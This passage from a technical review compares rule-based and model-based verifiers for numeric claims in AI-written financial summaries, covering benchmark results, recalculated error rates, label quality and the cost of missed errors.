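If the answer is 62,151, all the conditions can hold together and VeriFin returns "verified". If the answer is 57,467, the previous year's total from the next column, the conditions conflict and VeriFin returns "violated". If the program could not find a tagged fact for one of the components, it would abstain.

A calculator could also check this sum, but the solver identifies which conditions conflict, which can help a model correct its answer. Qwen3-30B corrected 46.3% of its rejected answers on the first attempt when given these details, compared with 6.5% when only told to try again. The two groups contained different questions, so the gap is only suggestive evidence that the details help.

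### How VeriFin compares with model judges

The VeriFin paper introduces XBRLFiling, a benchmark of 600 questions on 15 financial totals in the annual reports of 28 US companies. It also uses 67 questions from FinanceBench and 403 from TAT-DQA, a set of questions about financial documents.

VeriFin was compared with three methods that rely on a language model's judgement. The first simply asks a model whether the answer is correct. The second, FinDVer, has Claude Haiku 4.5 reason over retrieved passages. The third, VerifierFC, generates ten lines of reasoning and uses a small trained model to choose the best. The table shows results for answers by Qwen3-30B. Some counts were calculated from the published percentages.

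| Method | XBRLFiling: misses | Correct answers accepted | Abstained | FinanceBench: misses | Correct answers accepted | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 87 | 166 | 0% | 23 | 31 | 0% |
| FinDVer | 34 | 259 | 0% | 15 | 18 | 0% |
| VerifierFC | 27 | 77 | 71.3% | 5 | 7 | 65.7% |
| VeriFin | 0 | 304 | 0.3% | 0 | 24 | 22.4% |

On XBRLFiling, VeriFin accepted more correct answers than any other method and no wrong ones. On FinanceBench, it accepted fewer correct answers than the plain prompt, but the plain prompt also accepted 23 wrong ones.

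VeriFin missed no errors with any of the six answering models on any of the three datasets. With GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, its advantage nearly disappeared on XBRLFiling, where the plain prompt missed one error and the other methods missed none. The advantage remained on TAT-DQA, where the three other methods missed 19 to 31 errors.

These tests favour VeriFin in two ways. Its developers built the XBRLFiling questions from the same declared totals that VeriFin uses as formulas, so a suitable formula was nearly always available. Also, 19 of the 59 measures in its registry are specific to FinanceBench. The zero miss rates also come from small samples. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 99 wrong or unusable answers on XBRLFiling, and VeriFin missed none of them, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3%.

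### FinVerify: five protocols and one gate

Guan and colleagues added checks for errors that correct arithmetic leaves untouched. FinVerify has five protocols, one for each cause in their error study:

- Temporal integrity: every cited document was public by the date the question specifies.
- Source fidelity: the numbers appear in the evidence and agree with the tagged facts, where these exist.
- Comparability: the inputs match in period, unit, company and accounting basis, and the answer uses the requested unit.
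- Accounting integrity: the arithmetic is right and agrees with the totals the company declares.
- Financial-model fidelity: the formula fits the measure. If a question defines a ratio using average property and equipment over two years, that definition overrides the standard one.

In FinVerify, a language model extracts the inputs with a quotation for each, and a program discards any quotation that does not appear in the evidence. Fixed rules determine which protocols apply. FinVerify accepts an answer only if it passes every applicable protocol, rejects it if any protocol proves a violation, and otherwise abstains.

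Guan and colleagues mainly report the share of accepted answers that were correct. The next table converts their counts to the terms used in this reference, so an abstention counts as a flag. The table leaves out wrong answers that contained no usable number. The judge is Claude Haiku 4.5 with a plain prompt.

| Benchmark | Errors caught, FinVerify | Errors caught, judge | Correct answers flagged, FinVerify | Correct answers flagged, judge |
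|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBRLFiling | 95 of 96 (99%) | 92 of 96 (96%) | 17 of 501 (3%) | 247 of 501 (49%) |
| Agent Finance Reasoning | 169 of 190 (89%) | 70 of 190 (37%) | 98 of 167 (59%) | 12 of 167 (7%) |
| FinanceBench | 18 of 22 (82%) | 12 of 22 (55%) | 16 of 45 (36%) | 22 of 45 (49%) |
| FinQA | 44 of 93 (47%) | 67 of 93 (72%) | 86 of 483 (18%) | 333 of 483 (69%) |
| TAT-QA | 11 of 54 (20%) | 39 of 54 (72%) | 40 of 541 (7%) | 338 of 541 (62%) |

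For FinQA and TAT-QA, FinVerify had only a passage and a table, with no tagged facts or declared totals. It missed more than half of the errors on FinQA and four fifths on TAT-QA. These misses are hard to see from the published precision. On TAT-QA, 92.1% of the answers it accepted were correct, but accepting every answer would have given 90.9%. The judge caught more errors on both sets, but only by flagging most of the correct answers too.

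On Agent Finance Reasoning, the set of long answers by financial agents, FinVerify caught far more errors than the judge but also flagged more than half of the correct answers. Guan and colleagues did not analyse why. They also designed the protocols around errors in this same set, so the result may not carry over to new answers.

On three of the benchmarks, FinVerify used filing tables and tagged data that the judge did not have, so part of FinVerify's lead comes from better evidence.

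### The same answers through both systems

FinVerify's source and accounting checks follow VeriFin's approach. Guan and colleagues also reused the Claude Haiku 4.5 answers that VeriFin published, but they fetched the filings independently. They did not compare the two systems, but readers can do so using the published counts.

| Outcome | XBRLFiling: VeriFin | XBRLFiling: FinVerify | FinanceBench: VeriFin | FinanceBench: FinVerify |
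|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted | 455 | 484 | 28 | 29 |
| Correct, rejected | 46 | 17 | 9 | 6 |
| Wrong, accepted | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Wrong, rejected | 92 | 94 | 17 | 11 |
| Abstained | 7 | 4 | 13 | 17 |

On XBRLFiling, FinVerify rejected 29 fewer correct answers than VeriFin but missed one more wrong answer. Most firms would probably prefer that trade. On FinanceBench, FinVerify had four more misses than VeriFin, but these are doubtful because each answer matched a number or a change in the benchmark's written reference answer, such as 20.0 where the reference had "approximately $20 billion".

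The comparison gives little evidence that FinVerify's three additional protocols catch more errors on these questions. Guan and colleagues did not test the protocols separately, and questions about standard totals offer few chances to confuse one company with another or cite a document too early.

### Choosing to abstain

Abstention resembles the "unverifiable" verdict in Guo and colleagues' system, but it also covers cases where the program has the figures and cannot determine the formula. *FinVerBench* (2026), a benchmark for checking financial statements, likewise recommends a "not enough information" label when an error affects a figure missing from the verifier's input.

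The benefit of abstaining depends on how a firm handles the answers a checker abstains on. In the FinanceBench comparison, the counts imply that VeriFin abstained on 5 of the 22 wrong answers and FinVerify on 7. If a firm accepted those answers, VeriFin's recall would drop from 100% to 77% and FinVerify's from 82% to 50%. Solatorio's design guards against this by showing a verification mark only beside numbers that pass, so every other number is unverified by default.

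Abstentions also create work. VeriFin abstained on at most 2.7% of XBRLFiling questions but on 18% to 51% of FinanceBench questions, depending on the answering model. Often the filing contained the necessary values, but the program had failed to connect them to the right financial concepts. A better registry could therefore reduce the workload without letting more errors through.

FinVerify rejects an answer only when it fails a check against an authoritative source. If a trained text model reports the failure, FinVerify abstains instead. This rule also suits systems with a small verifier. A reviewer would then know that a claim with a low support score needs checking and that a claim with a proven conflict is wrong.

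### Where fixed rules run out

Many figures, such as those that appear only in management's discussion, have no tag, and even tagged figures can be hard to match. The SEC's tagging rule, in eCFR's *§ 232.405 Interactive Data File submissions*, requires a separate tag for each amount in the footnotes, but companies must create their own tag when no standard one fits, and a registry of standard concepts will not include it. Zhu and colleagues add that some tags are wrong or too broad, and that a missing tag does not prove the company left the figure out. The SEC data service they used covers only facts about the whole company, so a program relying on it could not check a single division's revenue.

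Some measures have no standard formula. Free cash flow is typically operating cash flow minus capital spending, but Deloitte's *4.11 Presentation of Free Cash Flow* reproduces guidance in which SEC staff warn that the term has no uniform definition. If a company uses a different formula, a program that applies the usual one will flag a correct figure as wrong, or accept a wrong figure that happens to match the usual formula.

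Fixed rules give consistent verdicts, but people have to choose the rules, even for standard measures. Zhu and colleagues wrote 216 rules to derive the correct answers for their benchmark. Only 22 came from an outside authority, and for the other 194, another reasonable choice would have changed some of the answers.

Rules also need to account for the words around a number. A program that compares only magnitudes will pass "fell by $6 million" when the amount rose by $6 million. In Zhu and colleagues' study, 350 claims about changes had figures that passed the value check, but 20 of them gave the wrong direction. Arithmetic usually cannot verify claims about causes or words such as "stable".

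The largest weakness is the language model that plans the check. In one case, VeriFin compared a correct answer for fiscal 2025 with facts for fiscal 2026. In another, it mistook property and equipment after depreciation for the amount before depreciation. Both errors caused false alarms. The planner could also cause a miss if it misread the question in the same way as the model that wrote the answer, because the solver would then approve the wrong figure as long as the arithmetic was correct. Using a different model for planning should make such shared mistakes less likely.

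### Which check for which claim

These results suggest the following division of work.

| Claim | Check |
|---|---|
| A plain figure with a matching tagged fact | Rules |
| A total, margin, ratio or growth rate with tagged inputs and a documented formula | Rules |
| A figure combined with a cause or description | Both |
| A figure found only in prose or an untagged table | Small verifier |
| An implied quantity, such as "stable debt" | Small verifier |
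| A company-defined measure | Rules, using the company's own definition |
| A calculated figure with a missing input or formula | A person |

The program should try the rules on every claim that contains a number, then decide how to check the claim based on whether it can find the inputs and formula. This is safer than relying on a model to label the claim's type, because those labels are often wrong.

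A claim should pass only if it passes every check that applies to it. A high support score should never override a proven conflict. If the rules can't settle a plain figure, the small verifier can check it, because the number should appear in the source text. If they can't settle a calculated figure, the program should flag the claim, because small verifiers do little better than chance on arithmetic.

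Suppose a summary states that Apple's gross margin rose from 46.2% to 46.9% in fiscal 2025 because of higher services revenue. The rules can use the tagged amounts to confirm both margins and the direction of the change. The small verifier then looks for a passage in the filing that gives services revenue as the reason. If it finds none, the whole sentence goes to a reviewer, with a note that the figures are correct but the explanation is unsupported.

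## What benchmark scores show about reliability

The small verifier has to check many of the claims that fixed rules cannot resolve, and benchmark scores are the main published evidence of how many errors it would miss. Some scores need converting first, and some printed figures are inconsistent with each other.

### Three tests of one small verifier

Sharma and colleagues tested their 7-billion-parameter verifier, and the untuned MiniCheck model it started from, on three sets of claims.

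| | FISCAL-data | FinDVer | Fin-Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the claims | A language model, from passages of SEC filings | Financial experts, from 10-K and 10-Q reports | People making financial claims in public |
| Where the errors come from | Language models edited the documents | Experts altered correct claims | Professional fact-checkers judged the claims false |
| Claims in the test | 1,784 | Probably 250, from a benchmark of 2,400 | Not stated |
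| Supported share (calculated) | 50% | 50% | About 61% |

FinDVer has the most careful labels of the three. An expert wrote each claim and marked the evidence for it. Experts made false claims by altering correct ones so that the marked evidence contradicted them. A second expert then judged each claim and agreed with the first on 90.3% of the labels, and a third settled the rest. On a sample of 60 claims, two financial professionals averaged 93.3% accuracy.

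One false claim about the payments company Paysign has the correct range for the 2023 stock price but the wrong figure for insider ownership, about 32% of shares instead of the 52% in the filing. The untuned verifier passed this claim and the tuned one flagged it.

Every false claim in FinDVer conflicts with something in the filing, so the benchmark does not test whether a verifier catches figures that have no basis in the source. The claims in the part that Sharma and colleagues used are also long, with a median of 45 words, and often contain several figures. The results may therefore not apply to a system that splits text into single-figure claims.

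Fin-Fact is less like checking a summary against a filing. *FinDVer* describes it as mainly a test of open-domain checking, in which a system must find its own evidence, and some of Fin-Fact's material is visual. Sharma and colleagues do not say what evidence they gave their verifier for the Fin-Fact claims.

### What "recall" means in the FISCAL results

Sharma and colleagues report that tuning raised recall on FISCAL-data by 26.8 percentage points, to 85.0%. Recall here is probably the share of supported claims the model accepted, not the share of errors it caught.

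The published scores imply that the tuned model misclassified 134 of the 892 claims in the positive class and 104 of the 892 in the other. The scores don't indicate which class is positive, because both classes are the same size. If "supported" is positive, the model wrongly flags 134 supported claims and misses 104 unsupported ones. If "unsupported" is positive, it wrongly flags 104 supported claims and misses 134 unsupported ones.

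Two pieces of evidence suggest that the published recall measures the share of supported claims the model accepts. First, the paper codes supported claims as 1. Stronger evidence comes from tests that left out one training module at a time. Without the paraphrase module, which supplies supported examples, recall fell from 85.0% to 53.0%. A model that has seen fewer supported examples should accept fewer supported claims, so this drop is expected. If recall instead measured the share of unsupported claims the model rejects, the drop would mean that the model became much more willing to accept unsupported claims after losing many of its supported examples.

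The next table gives the published scores and, in the last two columns, the rates calculated from them with "supported" as the positive class.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Unsupported claims missed | Supported claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, tuned on FISCAL (7 billion parameters) | 87.9% | 85.0% | 86.4% | 11.7% | 15.0% |
| MiniCheck, untuned (7 billion) | 79.7% | 58.2% | 67.3% | 14.8% | 41.8% |
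| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.0% | 27.2% | 41.6% | 3.7% | 72.8% |
| Qwen2-72B | 96.1% | 19.2% | 32.0% | 0.8% | 80.8% |
| Command R+ (104 billion) | 82.6% | 93.7% | 87.8% | 19.7% | 6.3% |
| Mixtral-8x22B (141 billion) | 85.9% | 93.8% | 89.7% | 15.5% | 6.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86.5% | 79.6% | 82.9% | 12.4% | 20.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.9% | 97.9% | 87.4% | 26.1% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 80.4% | 98.5% | 88.6% | 24.0% | 1.5% |
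| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 98.5% | 90.4% | 19.5% | 1.5% |

The 26.8-point gain in recall therefore reflects a fall in false alarms, from 41.8% to 15.0% of supported claims. The tuning also reduced misses, but only from 132 to 104. Sharma and colleagues have released their data and scripts, so a buyer can check this interpretation by counting the four outcomes.

The small tuned verifier has a slightly lower F1 than GPT-4o, but it misses fewer errors (104 against 174). GPT-4o has the higher F1 because it raises only 13 false alarms, while the verifier raises 134. Qwen2-72B misses the fewest errors because it rejects nearly everything, and it has the lowest F1 in the table.

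The tuned verifier's lead in catching errors is probably smaller than it looks, because it was trained on the same kinds of edits used in the test. Some of the labels also depend on a convention that the other models never learned. In one test document, Lockheed Martin's balance sheet shows 2020 retained earnings of $21,636 million, but an inserted sentence says a later audit adjustment changed the figure to $21,500 million. The claim repeats the $21,636 million figure, and FISCAL labels it unsupported. Gemini 1.5 Flash accepted the claim, and some accountants might too.

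Disagreements of this kind could explain a large part of the gap. If the four error modules contributed equally, the test contains 223 claims with an inserted conflict, which is more than GPT-4o's total misses. The sizes of the training, development and test sets are all multiples of eight, which fits an equal split. An equal split would also mean that the 1,784 test items come from only about 223 original claims, each used eight times, which would make the results less certain than if the items were independent.

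The balanced test also overstates how often the tuned verifier's flags would be correct in text with fewer unsupported claims. In the test, where half the claims are unsupported, 85.5% of the flags are correct. If only 10% of claims were unsupported, about 40% of the flags would be correct, assuming the same miss and false-alarm rates.

### The same verifier on expert-written claims

The tuned model's published scores on FinDVer are 89.0% precision, 58.4% recall and 75.6% accuracy. These figures fit a test on either 125 or 250 claims of each class. 125 is more likely because the development set for the relevant part of the benchmark has 250 claims in total and its labels are public.

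If "supported" is the positive class, the tuned and untuned models each accept 9 of the 125 unsupported claims, a miss rate of 7.2%. Tuning reduces false alarms from 68 to 52, but the tuned model still flags 41.6% of the supported claims. If "unsupported" is the positive class, the tuned model misses 41.6% of errors and falsely flags 7.2% of good claims. A firm could hardly use such a verifier as a safeguard, so it is worth running the scripts before relying on the more favorable interpretation.

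Even the better interpretation rests on only nine misses, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 13%. The two models have equal totals but didn't miss all the same claims. Sharma and colleagues print two false FinDVer claims, including the Paysign claim, that the untuned model passed and the tuned one caught. If both models passed nine false claims, the tuned model must have passed at least two that the untuned one had caught.

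Long claims may explain many of the false alarms. One supported claim gives a company's cash balance, accumulated deficit, goodwill, accounts payable and accrued expenses, and the verifier has to find all five figures before it can accept the claim. The untuned model rejected it, but the tuned model accepted it.

### Rival models on FinDVer

Sharma and colleagues write that their verifier substantially outperforms open models of similar size on these claims. Their comparison figures differ from those in the published *FinDVer* paper, which reports accuracy separately for a development set and a larger test set. All the figures below are for the information-extraction part of the benchmark and come from tests in which models read passages returned by a search.

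| Model | FISCAL's comparison | FinDVer, development set | FinDVer, test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 59.5% | 71.2% | 67.3% |
| GLM-4 (9 billion parameters) | 61.0% | 75.6% | 72.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Not included | 77.2% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 78.5% | 78.0% | 80.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.5% | 74.8% | 76.3% |
| MiniCheck, tuned on FISCAL | 75.6% | Not tested | Not tested |

The two sources roughly agree on GPT-4o but differ by 12 to 15 points on the small models. The FISCAL figures may come from an earlier version of the benchmark. Compared with the later figures, the FISCAL model has no advantage over similar models. GLM-4 also scored 75.6% on the development set, and Qwen2.5-7B, which had no financial training, got about four more of the 250 claims right.

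Those models had the advantage of writing out their reasoning before answering. When FinDVer tested Qwen2.5-7B with a prompt that asked for only a verdict, the model's average across all three parts of the benchmark fell from 72.4% to 61.6%. The FISCAL verifier produces a single token, so its main achievement is matching a reasoning model of its own size with much less computation per claim.

The test also leaves out claims that need a calculation. Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.2% on information extraction but 68.4% on numerical reasoning. Some of the errors on this benchmark come from the search. Four large models scored about 75% when they read the ten passages that OpenAI's embedding search ranked highest, which contained only about half of the evidence that experts had marked. They scored 82% to 84% when they received all of the marked evidence.

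### A misprint in the Fin-Fact scores

For the tuned verifier on Fin-Fact, Sharma and colleagues print a precision of 87.23%, a recall of 47.43% and an F1 of 60.69%. The first two figures give a different F1:

2 × 87.23 × 47.43 / (87.23 + 47.43) = 61.45

The printed accuracy of 62.59% helps locate the mistake. The untuned model's scores are consistent with one another and imply that supported claims make up 60.9% of the test. The tuned model was evaluated on the same test, so its scores should imply the same share. A precision of 84.23% would give that share and also the printed F1. The most likely explanation is therefore a single wrong digit, a 7 printed in place of the 4.

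With the correction, tuning probably lowered precision from 85.5% to 84.2%. The uncorrected figure of 87.2% had made tuning appear to raise it. The next table shows all three tests, using the corrected precision for Fin-Fact. All rates assume that "supported" is the positive class.

| Test | Errors missed, untuned | Errors missed, tuned | Good claims flagged, untuned | Good claims flagged, tuned |
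|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISCAL-data | 14.8% | 11.7% | 41.8% | 15.0% |
| FinDVer | 7.2% | 7.2% | 54.4% | 41.6% |
| Fin-Fact | 10% | 14% | 61% | 53% |

Tuning reduced false alarms on every test, but reduced misses only on the test built with the same error modules as the tuning data. On Fin-Fact, the main change was that the verifier accepted more claims. Its balanced accuracy rose only from about 64% to 67%, and its ordinary accuracy of 62.6% is barely above the roughly 61% that accepting every claim would score.

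This is good evidence that synthetic financial examples make a small verifier less likely to reject correct claims, but there is only weak evidence that they help it catch errors that the FISCAL modules did not generate.

### FinHalu: errors that models really made

Guo and colleagues built a test set called FinHalu from errors that GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo made when answering questions about filings. The recall they published directly gives the share of errors caught.

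The table compares the paper's 8-billion-parameter verifier with other systems. HHEM is a small general-purpose hallucination detector from Vectara. SelfCheckGPT asks a model the same question several times and treats statements that differ between answers as suspect. Self-RAG and CRAG are question-answering systems that assess the passages they retrieve.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
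| SelfCheckGPT | 69.4% | 76.5% | 72.8% |
| HHEM | 78.9% | 73.8% | 76.3% |
| FActScore | 74.2% | 79.3% | 76.7% |
| CRAG | 80.6% | 74.9% | 77.6% |
| Self-RAG | 81.2% | 77.1% | 79.1% |
| FinGround, 8 billion parameters | 92.7% | 90.2% | 91.4% |
| GPT-4o | 94.1% | 95.9% | 95.0% |

These scores are much better than FISCAL's on FinDVer. About 21% of claims are hallucinated across the four claim types for which Guo and colleagues give rates. If that share holds for the whole set, a precision of 92.7% means that the verifier falsely flags only about 2% of correct claims. But the two test sets are very different, since FinHalu has short claims in a style the verifier was trained on, while FinDVer has long claims that experts altered by hand.

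Part of the lead that Guo and colleagues' verifier has over the other systems comes from financial data. When they calibrated HHEM on 500 financial examples, its F1 rose from 76.3% to 81.7%. They project that it would reach about 86% with 3,200 examples, the number their own verifier had. That would narrow the gap from 15 points to 5, but the projection assumes a particular learning curve and nobody has run the experiment.

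The average F1 of 91.4% also covers claims that have little to do with numbers. F1 was highest on statements such as who the chief financial officer is (95.6%), and lowest on plain figures (88.1%), followed by comparisons (89.7%) and calculated figures (90.2%). These last three scores are a better guide than the average for a firm that wants to check numbers.

It is also unclear which labels were used to calculate the headline score. Guo and colleagues say that three experts labelled FinHalu, with a kappa of 0.83. But they also report an F1 of 90.8% against human labels on 200 examples, compared with 91.4% "against GPT-4o". If the headline score uses GPT-4o's labels, it partly measures how closely the verifier matches its teacher model. The two F1 scores are so close that the choice of labels hardly matters for F1. It could matter more for recall, because they found that GPT-4o favoured precision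 over recall on ambiguous wording, and they don't report recall separately against the human labels.

The verifier catches fewer errors in text by models other than GPT-4o. It missed 14.8% of errors in answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 9.8% in answers by GPT-4o. Precision also fell, to 90.1%, so changing the threshold to trade missed errors for false alarms could not fully recover the loss.

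### Values within 5% of the truth

The verifier did worst on the 50 near misses mentioned earlier, where Guo and colleagues report a recall of 71.4%, plus or minus 6.3 points.

No whole number of claims out of 50 gives the reported 71.4%, since 35 would be 70% and 36 would be 72%. The score would fit 35 out of 49, if one claim was left out of the test. The paper describes its margins as 95% intervals, but 6.3 points is about one standard error for a sample this small. A 95% interval would run from roughly 58% to 82%, so the verifier could miss between about a fifth and two fifths of these errors.

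Most of the missed errors were percentages off by at most 0.3 percentage points or amounts within 2% of the true value. A summary that gave Apple's gross margin as 46.7% instead of 46.9% would fall into this group.

A verifier's recall on a benchmark depends on how far the false values are from the true ones. The Paysign error, 32% instead of 52%, is relatively easy to detect because the values are far apart. A vendor who reports a single recall figure should be able to break it down by error size, with enough claims in the group with the smallest errors for a meaningful result. About 300 false claims in that group would narrow the 95% confidence interval for recall to around 5 percentage points on either side.

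### When every clean statement looks wrong

*FinVerBench* tests a related task, in which a model reads a company's balance sheet, income statement and cash flow statement and decides whether the numbers agree. The data come from 43 large US companies. Each altered set of statements contains one planted error, usually a change of 0.5% to 20% in a single line. The main comparison uses 43 clean sets of statements and 62 with an error.

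The smallest of the language models has 27 billion parameters, so none of them is a small verifier. The results are still useful because the benchmark reports false alarms on clean statements, which many tests leave out.

| System | Errors caught | Clean statements flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 51.6% | 0% | 68.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% | 60.8% |
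| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% | 65.6% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% | 76.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1% | 83.7% | 71.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% | 75.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.3% | 74.4% |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 74.3% |

Nine of the fourteen models flagged at least 95% of the clean statements. Seven of those nine flagged every statement, yet still got a higher F1 score than the rule-based checker, which raised no false alarms.

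The models' arithmetic was usually right. The benchmark's simplified statements omit many lines, while the prompt gave the models a checklist of totals to test. For Cisco, GPT-4.1 added cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and reported a conflict with total current assets of $35.0 billion. The other $16.8 billion was in assets that the simplified statement did not list. In 39 of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms, the difference was real but harmless in the same way.

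The checklist probably made the problem worse, and *FinVerBench* warns against treating the results as a ranking of the models. One model, MiniMax M2.5, also flagged everything under two other prompts, but *FinVerBench* did not test the other models with those prompts. A small verifier could make the same mistake if the search returns only part of a table, because the visible rows will not add up to the total.

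Claude Sonnet 4 raised no false alarms, but the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 flagged every clean statement. A firm that changes the model behind its checker therefore needs to test the checker again, even if the new model comes from the same developer and has better general scores. Claude Sonnet 4 was tested on only 43 clean statements, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 8%.

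### Errors outside the rules, and errors with telltale decimals

The rule-based checker in *FinVerBench* caught 52.8% of the full set of 1,942 planted errors. It tests 15 relationships that hold exactly in the clean data, such as assets equalling liabilities plus equity, so it was guaranteed to raise no false alarms but could catch only errors that broke one of those relationships. It found all 738 errors that broke a link between two statements, such as a different net income in each, but only 288 of the other 1,204. At its tightest setting, detection depended almost entirely on whether the checker had a rule for the altered line, not on the size of the error.

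Adding rules did not solve the problem. When the checker tested 30 relationships, it caught every error but also flagged every clean set of statements. Some of the new rules held only for complete statements. One compared capital spending with the total cash used in investing, which also includes acquisitions and other items missing from the data. VeriFin avoids this problem by using the totals that each company declares.

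Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score has a different weakness, which is that it depended partly on a formatting clue. When the benchmark's program raised $532 million by 0.5%, it wrote $534.66 million into a statement that otherwise used whole millions. The model often cited the odd decimals as a sign of error. After rounding removed this clue, its recall fell from 100% to 79.0%, or 49 of the 62 errors, still with no false alarms. Qwen 3 235B fell from 93.5% to 83.9%, while Llama 4 Maverick stayed at 66.1%.

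The 79.0% is the better estimate of how well the model compares figures. The episode also suggests that when a program inserts errors into a test set, its builders should check that the false values match the true ones around them in number of digits, rounding and format.

### When the labels are wrong

Human labels contain mistakes as well. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, including the 11 that MiniCheck's developers had collected for their own tests. They looked for doubtful labels in three steps:

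1. Four large language models judged every example. The researchers kept those where at least one model disagreed with the human label.
2. Three model judges assessed the reasoning behind each disagreement and rejected any that was incomplete, illogical or unfaithful to the document. This left 344 examples.
3. Two people reviewed each of the 344.

The reviewers concluded that 117 examples had the wrong label and that 159 were too ambiguous to have a single right answer. Together these are about 16% of the collection. Seo and colleagues warn against applying that percentage to the original benchmarks, because they had already filtered and rebalanced the examples.

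Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the models' ranking. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims.

| Model | Before | Rank | After | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0% | 1 | 86.0% | 1 |
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 73.4% | 2 | 81.2% | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7% | 3 | 85.4% | 2 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 (32 billion) | 70.8% | 4 | 82.9% | 3 |
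| R1-Llama3.3 (70 billion) | 69.7% | 5 | 81.7% | 4 |

MiniCheck scored higher than o1, a large reasoning model from OpenAI, before the researchers cleaned the data, and lower afterwards. The cleaning method may exaggerate this reversal. Reviewers only saw examples where at least one of four large models disagreed with the label, so a wrong label that all four accepted stayed in the data even if MiniCheck disagreed with it. The corrections therefore mostly favoured answers that large models tend to give. The researchers left those four models out of the ranking, but other large models probably share many of their judgements.

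The corrections raised the number of examples labelled supported from 872 to 897, even though the researchers removed some as ambiguous, and cut the number labelled unsupported from 869 to 693. More labels must therefore have changed from unsupported to supported than the other way. When a verifier correctly passes a claim wrongly labelled unsupported, it appears to have missed an error, which lowers its measured recall. If 5% of the unsupported labels in a test are wrong in this way, a perfect verifier would seem to miss 5% of errors.

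The financial benchmarks have not been through the same review, and their published agreement rates do not rule out similar problems. FISCAL's labels depend on two language models, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge could introduce systematic biases. The first two experts who labeled FinDVer disagreed on nearly one label in ten before a third stepped in, and reviewers revised 347 of the 2,400 examples. The FISCAL verifier misses only 9 of 125 claims, so two or three wrong labels would noticeably change its miss rate.

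In about 10% of the ambiguous examples that Seo and colleagues found, the ambiguity was about numerical precision, such as whether a document that gives 1000.3 supports a claim of 1000. A test of financial claims should state its rounding rule before anyone labels the data. Otherwise, two verifiers could receive different scores only because they round differently.

Small verifiers were still weak on complex claims after the cleaning. On CoverBench, a collection of such claims that includes some about financial tables, MiniCheck scored 59.3%, while o1 scored 75.1% with worked examples in its prompt. Seo and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 25,200 synthetic claims that require combining facts from several documents. Its CoverBench score rose from 58.5% to 66.0%, but it was still 9.1 percentage points behind o1 on the claims most like those in financial reports.

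### Comparisons with old models

Most of these comparisons use large models that are now obsolete. Sharma and colleagues compared their verifier with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and open models from 2024. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o as both teacher and baseline. A small verifier that came close to GPT-4o may be far behind a current large model, so these tables are a poor basis for choosing between a small verifier and a large model. *FinVerBench* includes newer models such as GPT-5.5, but no small verifiers.

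The small models are old too. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck builds on InternLM2.5, and FinGround's verifier builds on Llama 3. On the FinDVer test set, average accuracy rose from 66.5% for Qwen2-7B to 70.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, one model generation later. Applying the same financial training to a recent small model would probably give better results than any in this section.

Newer summarisers also make different mistakes from those in FinHalu, which come from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Zhu and colleagues found that current models attach a correct number to the wrong account far more often than they get digits wrong. FISCAL-data includes errors similar to these wrong-account ones, but Sharma and colleagues do not report results for each type of error. Results on these benchmarks therefore do not show a verifier's recall on the mistakes that current models make most often.

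## What a missed error costs and what a false alarm costs

A verifier that misses one error in ten may be good enough for an analyst's notes but far too weak for a regulatory filing. The harm from a missed error depends on who relies on the figure and who else might notice the mistake. A false alarm mostly takes up the time of whoever has to clear it.

### One wrong figure in three documents

Suppose a company's annual revenue fell from $4.25 billion to $4.20 billion. A model writes that revenue was $4.30 billion, and the verifier accepts the claim. The figure is only 2.4% too high, but a reader who relies on it would think revenue rose 1.2% when it fell 1.2%.

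In an internal draft, the analyst who requested the summary or the colleague who reviews the analyst's work can still catch a wrong figure. Correcting it then takes minutes. It takes longer once the figure has entered a valuation model, because someone must redo every calculation that used it. No outsider has relied on the figure, so the rules that apply are mostly the firm's own rules for supervising staff and software.

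After a client report goes out, usually only the client can still catch an error in it. Many clients pay for these reports to avoid reading the filings themselves, so they are unlikely to check. If the error is found, the firm has to send every recipient a correction and work out whether anyone acted on the wrong figure.

Legal duties apply at this stage too. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US brokerage firms, and its Rule 2210 prohibits false or misleading statements to the public. The main federal antifraud rule for securities, Rule 10b-5, prohibits untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. Breaking Rule 10b-5 generally requires intent or recklessness, so an honest mistake usually doesn't violate it. A firm that kept using a summariser it knew to be unreliable would have a weaker defence.

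More people review a regulatory filing. Finance staff, lawyers and auditors usually read a 10-K before the chief executive and chief financial officer certify it. Auditors test the financial statements, but they mainly read management's discussion for conflicts with those statements. If the discussion gave revenue as $4.30 billion and the income statement showed $4.20 billion, they would probably notice. They are less likely to catch a wrong growth rate for one product if it appears only in the discussion. If an error is published, the company may have to amend the filing. By then investors may have traded on the figure, and data services may have copied it.

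An error is less likely to survive in a filing than in a client report, but one that survives in a filing does more harm. For many firms, a verifier may prevent the most harm in client reports, because few checks come after it.

### Why 5% is not a safe limit

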